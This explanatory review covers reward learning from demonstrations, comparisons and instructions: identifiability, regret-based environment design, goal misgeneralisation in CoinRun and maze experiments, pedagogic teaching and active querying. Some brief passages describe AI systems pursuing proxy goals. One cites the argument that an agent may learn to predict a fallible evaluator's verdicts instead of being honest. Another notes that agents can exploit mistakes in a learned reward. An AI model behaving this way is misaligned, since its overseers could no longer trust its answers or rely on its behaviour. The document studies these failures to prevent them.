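Rolland and colleagues ran experiments in a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go astray. Observing demonstrators at two different error rates was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. In a second grid, wind pushed the demonstrator around, and the reward was unidentifiable because nobody could influence the wind. But four demonstrators, each with a different wind pattern, were enough to train an optimal policy for new patterns. The researchers also prove a general condition for when this kind of transfer works. If a demonstration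 in the new environment would add no further constraints on the reward, any reward function that fits the old environments gives optimal behaviour in the new one. This condition is easier to satisfy than full identification for a developer who knows where the system will work.

A deadline can replace a second environment, because the same person chooses differently with ten steps left than with two. Cao and colleagues show that observing these choices can determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows what the person gains at the end. For example, the farthest square on a 10 × 10 table is 18 moves from a corner. If the person starts in that corner and can stay put there, and moves always succeed, 19 steps are enough to do this.

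All the results in this group assume that the learner knows how often the demonstrator takes each action, even the rarest, at every stage before the deadline if there is one. A handful of demonstrations can't provide that, so the choice of the next environment matters more when the learner has only a few.

### Choosing the next environment by regret

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner look for the environment where its current beliefs would serve it worst. It draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret across the sample, and then it picks the environment where this lowest regret is highest:

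max over environments of (min over policies of expected regret)

The demonstrator performs the task there, the learner updates its posterior, and the cycle repeats until the budget of demonstrations runs out.

In the mug example, the original table scores 0 because following the wall is best under all four goals. If the laptop is by the wall and the person is out of the way, the best hedge is to go round the laptop. This has a regret of 1 under P and N and 0 under L and B, so the layout scores 0.5. If the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of the wall, the best hedge is to avoid both, and the layout scores 1 because that is the average regret. The learner therefore chooses this last layout, where one reliable demonstration separates all four goals.

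An environment scores above zero only if no single policy is best under every reward function in the sample, so the method favours environments that can distinguish between those functions. It also avoids using demonstrations to resolve ambiguity that wouldn't affect behaviour in any available environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest score under the full posterior falls to zero, optimising the average reward function gives optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover environments the designer left out.

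They illustrate the method with mazes that contain three goal squares and some lava. The demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze would never reveal the other two. After the learner had chosen three mazes, its estimate showed all three goals and most of the lava. For larger problems they use an approximate version, which they tested in continuous mazes and on simulated robots. They report that choosing the environments reduced the number of demonstrations needed and made the learned rewards more robust to changes in how the environment works.

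### Demonstrators who want different things

Demonstrators with different habits or levels of patience can be as useful as different environments, but only if they share a goal. Suppose one person wants to protect the laptop (L) and another the person at the table (P), and the learner assumes they want the same thing. On the table with the laptop and the person at opposite ends of the wall, the first demonstrator goes round only the laptop and the second goes round only the person. At least one of these demonstrations is a serious mistake under L, P or B, while both are just needless detours under N. With a β of 1, the learner assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to N, under which neither thing matters, and the arm carries the coffee close past both. This has a regret of 9 by the first demonstrator's goal and 19 by the second's.

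Whether the learner notices depends on how reliable it believes the demonstrators are. N gives this pair of demonstrations a probability of about 4% with a β of 1, which is hardly suspicious, but about 1 in 23,000 with a β of 5, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. The equations of Cao and colleagues can also expose a conflict, because they may have no solution if the demonstrators pursue different rewards. But a small problem leaves few spare equations to reveal the conflict, and the two-square table has only one out of four.

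Amin and colleagues' split between θ and R allows for differences between tasks only if the learner knows them in advance. A learner that doesn't know how its demonstrators differ can keep a separate posterior for each one. This prevents the false compromise on N, but each person then has to demonstrate in enough environments for the learner to identify their goal.

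## Finding the rare situations that separate the goals

A developer with a good simulator can train a system in millions of situations without demonstrations, because a program computes the reward in each one. But if only a few of those situations would separate the intended goal from a proxy, and the developer doesn't know which, ordinary training may miss them.

Early evidence from CoinRun suggests that a few situations that separate the goals can be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

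They also estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see it. The estimate matters because such accidents are common. When Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right, it still got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin was elsewhere. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got the coin only 3.63 percentage points less often.

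The extra variety doesn't always have to cover every case. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region near the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew to vary the position of the reward.

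### Why average reward tolerates a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training without that knowledge. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if some behaviour that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner qualify. They qualify even if walls block off the corner, because all behaviour, including avoiding the cheese, is then equally good for the proxy. A level where walls block off the cheese doesn't qualify, because all behaviour then does equally well under the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β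 in deployment.

Standard training maximizes average return, but in practice only approximately. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy within ε of the maximum. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short under the true goal.

For example, a training set might have 10,000 levels, 100 of them with the cheese away from the corner, so α is 0.01. Reaching the cheese earns 1, missing it earns 0, and ε is 0.02. A mouse that always goes to the corner misses the cheese in those 100 levels and averages 0.99, which is within ε of the maximum of 1. If 95% of deployment levels have the cheese away from the corner, the mouse averages only 0.05 in deployment.

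With 300 distinguishing levels, the same mouse would average 0.97 and training would have to reject it. But a mouse that missed the cheese in 200 of the 300 would average 0.98 and could still pass.

The theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it will happen. Longer training can help to prevent it by making ε smaller.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

The alternative is to judge a policy by the levels where its regret is highest. This objective is called minimax expected regret:

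min over policies of (max over distributions of levels of expected regret)

A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any level where it misses reachable cheese, so it far exceeds this limit even if only one level in a million is like that.

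The bound in this second theorem doesn't include α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum. An imperfect adversary raises the bound by as much as it may fall short of the worst regret. If it can only get within 0.05, for example, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

Minimising regret is different from maximising the worst-case return. An unsolvable level has a regret of 0, because no policy could have done better, but it also has the lowest return. An adversary that minimises return will therefore choose unsolvable levels, and the agent learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, for most training distributions about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner.

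The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose cheese is hidden behind one of two doors and the mouse can open only one. Its best policy is to choose at random, which has an expected regret of 0.5 wherever the cheese is. A policy that also ignores visible cheese half the time in other levels has a regret of 0.5 there too, so its worst-case regret is no higher and training doesn't penalize this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement by Beukman and colleagues could fix the problem.

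### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, they built three mazes on 13 × 13 grids. The share of situations that separate the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% included for comparison.

| Maze | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | The cheese is off the dish | About 1% |
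| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here is domain randomisation, which draws each new batch of levels from a fixed distribution. When distinguishing levels made up less than the share shown in the table, agents trained this way did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. The 2% share that worked in CoinRun would therefore have been too small in two of these mazes.

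The researchers compared this with two methods that favour levels where the agent's regret is high. Prioritised level replay samples random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store of 4,096 for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level once sampling had found it.

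Both methods need the best possible return on a level to calculate regret. One estimator used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level, and the other computed the true maximum with a graph algorithm. Computing the true maximum is feasible in a small maze, though in Keys and Chests it meant checking 21,600 collection orders for every level.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods were robust at a share of 1%, and some were robust at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, even the lowest, 0.001%. With the settings the researchers report for the two cheese mazes, a run draws about 1.6 million random levels, so only about 16 of them would be distinguishing at that share. Training took roughly twice as long.

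Training longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

These results have two caveats. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers included the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy. With one copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. There were also failures that can't be seen in the averages. When the researchers tested agents from Cheese in the Corner on 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place, some agents still missed the cheese in certain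 places.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

The results were good except in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL, with regret estimated from the agent's own best attempt, did worse than domain randomisation.

Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but spends so long collecting keys that it never opens more than one before time runs out. If it opens 0.9 chests on average, its true regret is 2.1 chests, but the estimate is only 0.1 because it is measured against the agent's own best of one. In an ordinary level where the agent's best is three chests and its average is 2.5, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore selects the ordinary level, and ACCEL generates more levels like it. Domain randomisation at least keeps showing the agent distinguishing levels at their original rate.

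The estimate works better in the cheese mazes because a mouse that ignores the cheese can still run into it by chance. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high score by luck.

One remedy is to train a separate policy to find the best possible return. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, a method that does this for each level it evaluates, which takes a lot of compute if learning a level requires many attempts. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes wrong regret estimates as a fundamental challenge for this kind of training.

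*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on the agent's own predictions of its return from each position. Suppose an agent averages 0.3 from the start of a level, but on one attempt it wanders to a square from which it averages 0.8. If each move always has the same result and we ignore discounting, a better policy could go to that square deliberately, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. This holds even if the attempt failed. The full estimate applies this reasoning along the whole path and sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, in case the level is impossible.

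Mead and colleagues tested the new estimate in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key. Random mazes rarely need the key, so levels that do are hard to find, much like levels that distinguish between goals. Level replay did extremely poorly with the older estimates, but with the new one it beat every existing method they compared. A program that builds the maze while the agent explores it did better still, especially in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train.

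These experiments measured whether agents could solve hard mazes, not which goal they had learned. The new estimate could fail in exactly the cases that matter for goal misgeneralisation. If an agent always ignores the cheese in a level, it never solves that level, so the level scores zero. The critic's predictions may also reflect the proxy goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's values did not discernibly change when a coin was visible, so an estimate based on that critic might show no regret when the agent ran past the coin.

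The right levels may also be harder to find late in training than early on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and if the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new object's other feature. They trained only one agent on each sequence, but the pattern held across many sequences.

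These mazes had only one object during training, so nothing in the second stage penalised the old preference. This suggests that a developer can't count on further ordinary training to remove a proxy. Developers also can't easily predict which proxy to look for. These agents usually relied more on shape than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem or a red line usually went by colour. Searching for regret doesn't require such predictions.

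### What the method takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward there is right.

The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose. In the mug example, a simulator that always moves the laptop and the person together would never produce a table that separates L from P, however good the adversary was. Better editing can help. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original distribution had no distinguishing levels, but this still required a simulator in which the cheese could move.

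The assumption about reward is harder to meet, because designers often write rewards for ordinary cases and the adversary looks for unusual ones. If the reward is wrong in those cases, training will teach the wrong behaviour.

More searching can't help with one kind of proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that gets its reward from a fallible evaluator. Even if every verdict in training is correct, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest. These two goals lead to different behaviour only where the evaluator makes a mistake, and there the proxy earns more reward, so an adversary that found such cases would make the problem worse.

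A learner with only demonstrations doesn't have even an imperfect reward for new situations. Suppose the arm has inferred N, "follow the wall", when the intended goal is L. An adversary that measures regret under N will find none on any table, because following the wall is always best under N. If it used the true reward, it could find the table from the regret example, where following the wall has a regret of 9 under L.

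The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues avoids this by measuring regret across all the goals that still fit, but the learner can look for a table that supports L only if L is already among its candidates. An adversary with the true reward needs no list of candidates, since any behaviour that falls short produces regret. It can also check a million levels without anyone's help. A person can demonstrate in only a few, so someone has to choose the informative situations before the person starts.

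## Demonstrations chosen to teach, and words added to them

Doing a task well and showing someone what the task is can call for different behaviour. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook with a novice watching might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly and in plain view after touching the chicken, because the novice has to learn to keep raw meat away from other food.

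Ho and colleagues model a teacher as someone who works out what each demonstration would lead a learner to believe, and favours the ones that point to the right goal:

P(teacher picks demonstration | goal) = P(goal | demonstration)^α / (sum of the same term over all available demonstrations)

Here P(goal | demonstration) is the posterior of a learner who thinks the demonstrator is just doing the task. The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is 0, the teacher picks a demonstration at random, and as α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most informative one.

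In the mug example, suppose a demonstrator with goal L can choose between two tables. The original table leaves the probability of L at 25%, while the table with the laptop and the person at opposite ends of the wall raises it to 99.3% with a β of 5. The demonstrator chooses the more informative table 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.25) ≈ 80% of the time if α is 1, and 94% of the time if α is 2.

People do behave somewhat like this. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues had 60 people move through a small grid with three possible goal squares. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route ruled out the other goals better than the rest. People who were demonstrating for a partner took that route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

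Another 60 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered back and forth between several safe colours. Those showing it returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it. They still won about as many points, since extra steps on safe tiles lost them no points. A standard IRL algorithm learned the true reward better from the paths of those showing the task, even though it assumes that demonstrators are only doing it.

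### When a worse performance teaches more

Teaching can also be worth a sacrifice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ.

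Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that assumes expert behaviour can then infer only that θ is below 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have estimated θ at 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.02 in the demonstration and gained 4.1 from what the robot made.

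Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Expert demonstrations therefore aren't always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects them.

They also simulated navigation on a grid with 500 different reward functions. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who balanced reward against information also visited other good areas, and the robot had lower regret than it did with the expert.

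The robot learned best when it expected a moderately noisy human. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not signal which one was right.

Finding the best joint behaviour in these games takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation by an exponential factor, which let them solve larger problems. The simulated human still taught in these problems, and the robot earned more reward for the human by interpreting the human's behaviour as teaching.

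### Choosing the fewest demonstrations

A teacher who can write down the reward function can compute which demonstrations to give. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, turn each candidate demonstration into half-space constraints on the feature weights. They draw random weights from a box, measure the share that satisfies all the constraints so far, and add the demonstration that shrinks this share the most.

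In Cakmak and Lopes's navigation tasks, the best starting points were those where the decision was close. If a robot takes the long way round from a place where the detour is only just worthwhile, the learner learns a lot about how bad the short way is. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks and 8 times as many on the other two. Cakmak and Lopes also asked people to choose the starting points, and found that explaining the idea to them made their choices more informative.

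In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) found a flaw in measuring uncertainty by volume. Suppose two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. One demonstration implies w · x ≥ 0 and the other implies w · x ≤ 0, so w · x must be exactly 0. The weights that satisfy this form a flat slice with no volume. The method then measures zero uncertainty and stops, even if the demonstrations don't constrain the weights on the other features.

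Their alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, doesn't measure volume:

1. Find the best policy under the true reward, and the feature totals that each action leads to.
2. Write down all the half-spaces that this policy implies.
3. Drop any half-space that the others already imply.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from every starting point, and note which of the remaining half-spaces each one implies.
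5. Pick the demonstration that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until they are all covered.

Step 3 uses a linear program to search for weights that lie inside all the other half-spaces but outside the one being tested. If there are none, that half-space is redundant.

Brown and Niekum work through a grid with two features. It has two rows of three squares, with the goal at the top left, a grey square at the top middle and white squares elsewhere. Let w be the reward for a white square, g the reward for the grey one, and 0.9 the discount factor. From the top right, the best policy goes down and round instead of straight across the grey square, so

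w × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≥ w + 0.9g + 0.81w

which simplifies to g ≤ 2.539w. The policy also implies w ≤ 0, because if white squares had a positive reward it would be better to stay on them than to finish.

From the bottom middle, the policy goes left instead of up through the grey square, which implies g ≤ w. This is redundant because it follows from the other two, so a demonstration that starts there covers only w ≤ 0. A demonstration that starts at the top right covers the two half-spaces that aren't redundant, so the procedure picks it and stops. A learner that saw only the demonstration from the bottom middle might conclude that grey and white squares are equally bad, and would then cut across the grey square when starting from the top right.

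Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action on a single square.

| Method | Actions demonstrated | Wrong actions by the learner | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | None |
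| Shrinking the volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | Almost 3 hours |

Dropping the redundant half-spaces cut the number of demonstrations by nearly three quarters. Choosing demonstrations at random took about as many as the set-cover method, but the learner made 15 times as many mistakes.

The greedy choice in step 5 may not find the smallest possible set. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that, even for a simpler learner that copies actions without inferring a reward, finding the smallest set is as hard as the general set-cover problem, which has no known efficient solution. The paper also bounds how many extra demonstrations the greedy choice can add, and this bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of available actions.

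The set-cover method teaches behaviour on one grid, and it can leave the reward ambiguous. If a white square has a reward of −1, grey rewards of −3 and −10 both satisfy g ≤ 2.539w. Suppose the true grey reward is −10. On a larger grid where the detour adds a penalty of 5, a learner that settled on −3 would cross the grey square when it should go round. To avoid this, a teacher would have to include candidate demonstrations from other environments. The method also needs the true reward as input, so a person who can't write their goal down can only follow the general advice to demonstrate close decisions.

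### Should the learner assume it is being taught?

If a learner knows that someone chose the demonstrations in order to teach, what they left out is evidence too. Brown and Niekum use this by multiplying the usual likelihood of a candidate reward function by

exp(−λ × gap)

The gap measures how far the demonstrations differ in informativeness from the set the set-cover method would have chosen for that candidate, and λ is the learner's confidence that it has a good teacher. A candidate loses probability if a teacher with that goal would have shown more informative demonstrations. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than one using standard Bayesian IRL. But the set-cover method had generated those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption that it had a good teacher was true by design.

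Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the assumption is false. They call a person who just does the task "literal" and one who tries to teach it "pedagogic". They use the same terms for robots, depending on which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it knows that the pavement is always fine. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits, and then sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, concludes that the grass is off limits with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the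 person is teaching, is 100% sure, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking home, the grass may still be allowed, but the pedagogic robot has ruled that out.

The opposite mistake is milder. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person is less confident than it could be, but in this example its best guess is always right.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

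| Human | Robot | Why it does at least as well as the pair below |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | This robot is the best response to this human |
| Pedagogic | Literal | Teaching helps a literal robot, or at least does no harm |
| Literal | Literal | This robot is the best response to this human |
| Literal | Pedagogic | |

They then tested both robots on the paths people had taken across the coloured tiles in Ho and colleagues' experiment. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with pedagogic people, though that difference wasn't significant.

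One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model describes. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the people asked to show the task better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those asked to do it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at that level, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways.

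Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, criticise robots that assume everyone uses the same strategy. Milli and Dragan, however, found that the pedagogic robot was equally accurate whether or not it estimated how pedagogic each person was. A model that is better at predicting behaviour can also be worse for inferring goals. In an example they construct with nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as a rival does, yet it gives the true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, against the rival's 14.8%. The first model is better at predicting behaviour that only one goal could produce, which doesn't help the learner infer the goal, and worse at predicting behaviour that two goals share.

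A sensible policy for a developer is therefore to encourage people to teach but have the learner interpret their demonstrations literally. This gives up some of the possible benefit, but the learner is less likely to become certain of a wrong goal just because someone happened not to demonstrate something.

### Adding words

A person can also say what matters. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a teaching game in which language became less effective than demonstrations when teacher and learner perceived things differently, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. These results suggest using both language and demonstrations.

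In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues pair each demonstration of carrying the mug with a short instruction. People often leave instructions incomplete, for example by saying "stay away" without saying from what, so a language model fills in the missing part. The model receives the instruction, a description of the scene, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. The completed instruction has to explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstration takes a detour around the laptop, the completed instruction might be "stay away from the laptop". If several completions fit, the model returns all of them.

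Next, the language model marks which parts of the situation matter for the completed instruction. A situation here is a list of 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. The mark mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. The reward model then trains on the usual IRL loss plus λ times a masking loss, where λ sets how much the masking counts:

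masking loss = sum over situations and numbers j of (1 − mⱼ) × |r(situation with j changed) − r(situation)|

For "stay away from the laptop", the numbers for the person's position are marked 0. If adding random noise to one of them changes the reward from −2 to −1.4, the loss is 0.6. The numbers for the laptop's position are marked 1, so noise in them adds nothing to the loss. Training therefore pushes the reward not to depend on the person's position, even if the demonstrations happened to keep away from both the person and the laptop.

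Deleting the numbers marked 0 would be simpler, but one wrong mark would then remove information permanently. With the masking loss, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. In simulation, deleting the numbers took up to 33% more demonstrations than the masking loss to reach comparable performance. A model that received the same instructions as input but used no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL. Since both models had the instructions, this difference comes from the marks.

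Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than that of the model without marks, and 59.4% lower when the marks were known to be correct.

The tests of vague instructions were narrower, covering only six preferences, each to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The language model completed 76.4% of the instructions correctly, where a completion counted as correct if at least one of the model's suggestions matched the intended instruction. The researchers ran it five times and trained the reward model on the most accurate run, so the later results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Completing the instructions raised the share of marked numbers that really mattered from 53% to 71%. But about 12% of the numbers that mattered were still marked 0, and in those cases the masking loss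 trains the reward model to ignore something the person cares about. The demonstrations on the real arm came from two experts following assigned preferences, so they don't show how well the method works for people with preferences of their own.

The marks also involve an assumption much like the pedagogic robot's, which is that anything the instruction doesn't mention is irrelevant. "Stay away from the laptop" fits both L, where only the laptop matters, and B, where the person matters too, but under this assumption Masked IRL favours L. If the speaker didn't mention the person because they took it for granted that the robot shouldn't pass hot coffee close to someone, the intended goal is B. On the table with the laptop and the person at opposite ends of the wall, the arm would then go round only the laptop, with a regret of 19.

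A vague instruction is even harder to interpret on the original table. If the shortest path runs down the middle, the route along the wall is farther from both the laptop and the person, so "stay away" could refer to either. A language model that reasons correctly will return both completions, so the learner will have to ask which one the speaker meant.

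## Asking about cases where the candidate goals disagree

If "stay away" could refer to the laptop or the person, the learner can ask which one the speaker meant. People will only answer so many questions, so it matters which ones the learner asks. Researchers call this active reward learning, and most versions of it follow the same loop:

1. Turn the demonstrations into a posterior over the candidate goals.
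2. Generate a set of possible questions.
3. Score each question by how useful its answer is likely to be.
4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the posterior with the answer, using Bayes' rule.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when no question is worth asking or the budget has run out.

Step 5 needs a model of how people answer. For a choice between two paths, the usual model is the noisily rational formula applied to those two paths alone:

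P(person picks path 1 | R) = exp(R(path 1)) / (exp(R(path 1)) + exp(R(path 2)))

If path 1 is better by 2 units of reward, for example, the person picks it 88% of the time.

With four candidate goals, the update takes a few multiplications. But if the reward function is a neural network, computing an exact posterior over all its parameters is impractical. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a shortcut. The learner first trains the network on a few comparisons that a person has already answered and finds the main directions in which the parameters moved during training. It then keeps a posterior over only those directions and updates it after each new answer.

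### Kinds of question

In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), the learner asks for a demonstration from a situation of its choice. It draws reward functions from its posterior, works out the best policy for each, and picks the situation where it is most uncertain what the demonstrator would do. In one test, the demonstrator wanted to reach 0.15 on a line of 21 points from −1 to 1. The initial demonstration covered only the three points at each end, so the target could have been almost anywhere in between. The learner asked what to do at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Each answer roughly halved the range, and after the fourth the learner had the right policy.

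On a 15 × 15 grid with a single goal square, this method needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as random choice to reach the same error. But it had no apparent advantage on a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own independent reward. There, an answer about one square gave the learner no information about the others, so the choice of square made little difference. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) also addresses how to choose the most informative demonstrations, because human demonstrations can be expensive.

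Choosing between two paths takes less skill than demonstrating one. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a program generates two paths that a vehicle could physically follow and asks a person which is better. In a driving simulator, this method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new paths for them.

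A comparison yields at most 1 bit of information, and sometimes none. On the original mug table, all four goals rank the three routes identically, so the learner can't tell the goals apart by asking the person to compare routes. It has to show a different layout or ask the question in words.

The different layout can be imaginary. ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues describe in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), generates hypothetical behaviour and asks the person to judge it, so the learner can find out that spilling coffee on a keyboard is bad without anyone spilling it. In simulated experiments, which included navigation and car racing, ReQueST needed fewer questions than the methods it was compared with, and its reward models worked well in new environments. It also revealed, before deployment, cases where an agent could exploit a mistake in the learned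 reward.

ReQueST doesn't start from a demonstration, but a learner can combine it with one. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) used ReQueST for comparison, first training its four reward models on an expert demonstration and then having a person accept or reject individual states.

### Scoring the questions

The score determines which question the learner asks, and three scores are common.

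Sadigh and colleagues use volume removal. To update on an answer, the learner multiplies the weight of each candidate goal by the probability of that answer under that goal. Volume removal measures how much total weight this is likely to remove, before the learner rescales the weights to sum to 1:

volume removed = 1 − (sum over answers of P(answer)²)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use expected information gain instead. This is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the goal:

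information gain = H(answer) − (average over goals of H(answer | goal))

H is uncertainty in bits. The second term is high when the person would find it hard to choose, so the score favours questions that the learner can't predict but the person can answer confidently.

The remaining score is the expected fall in regret:

fall in regret = (lowest expected regret now) − (average over answers of the lowest expected regret afterwards)

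In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) use an equivalent score, the expected gain in the value of the learner's behaviour. The three scores could also rank questions about written reward functions, or cases for a person to label to help choose among trained models.

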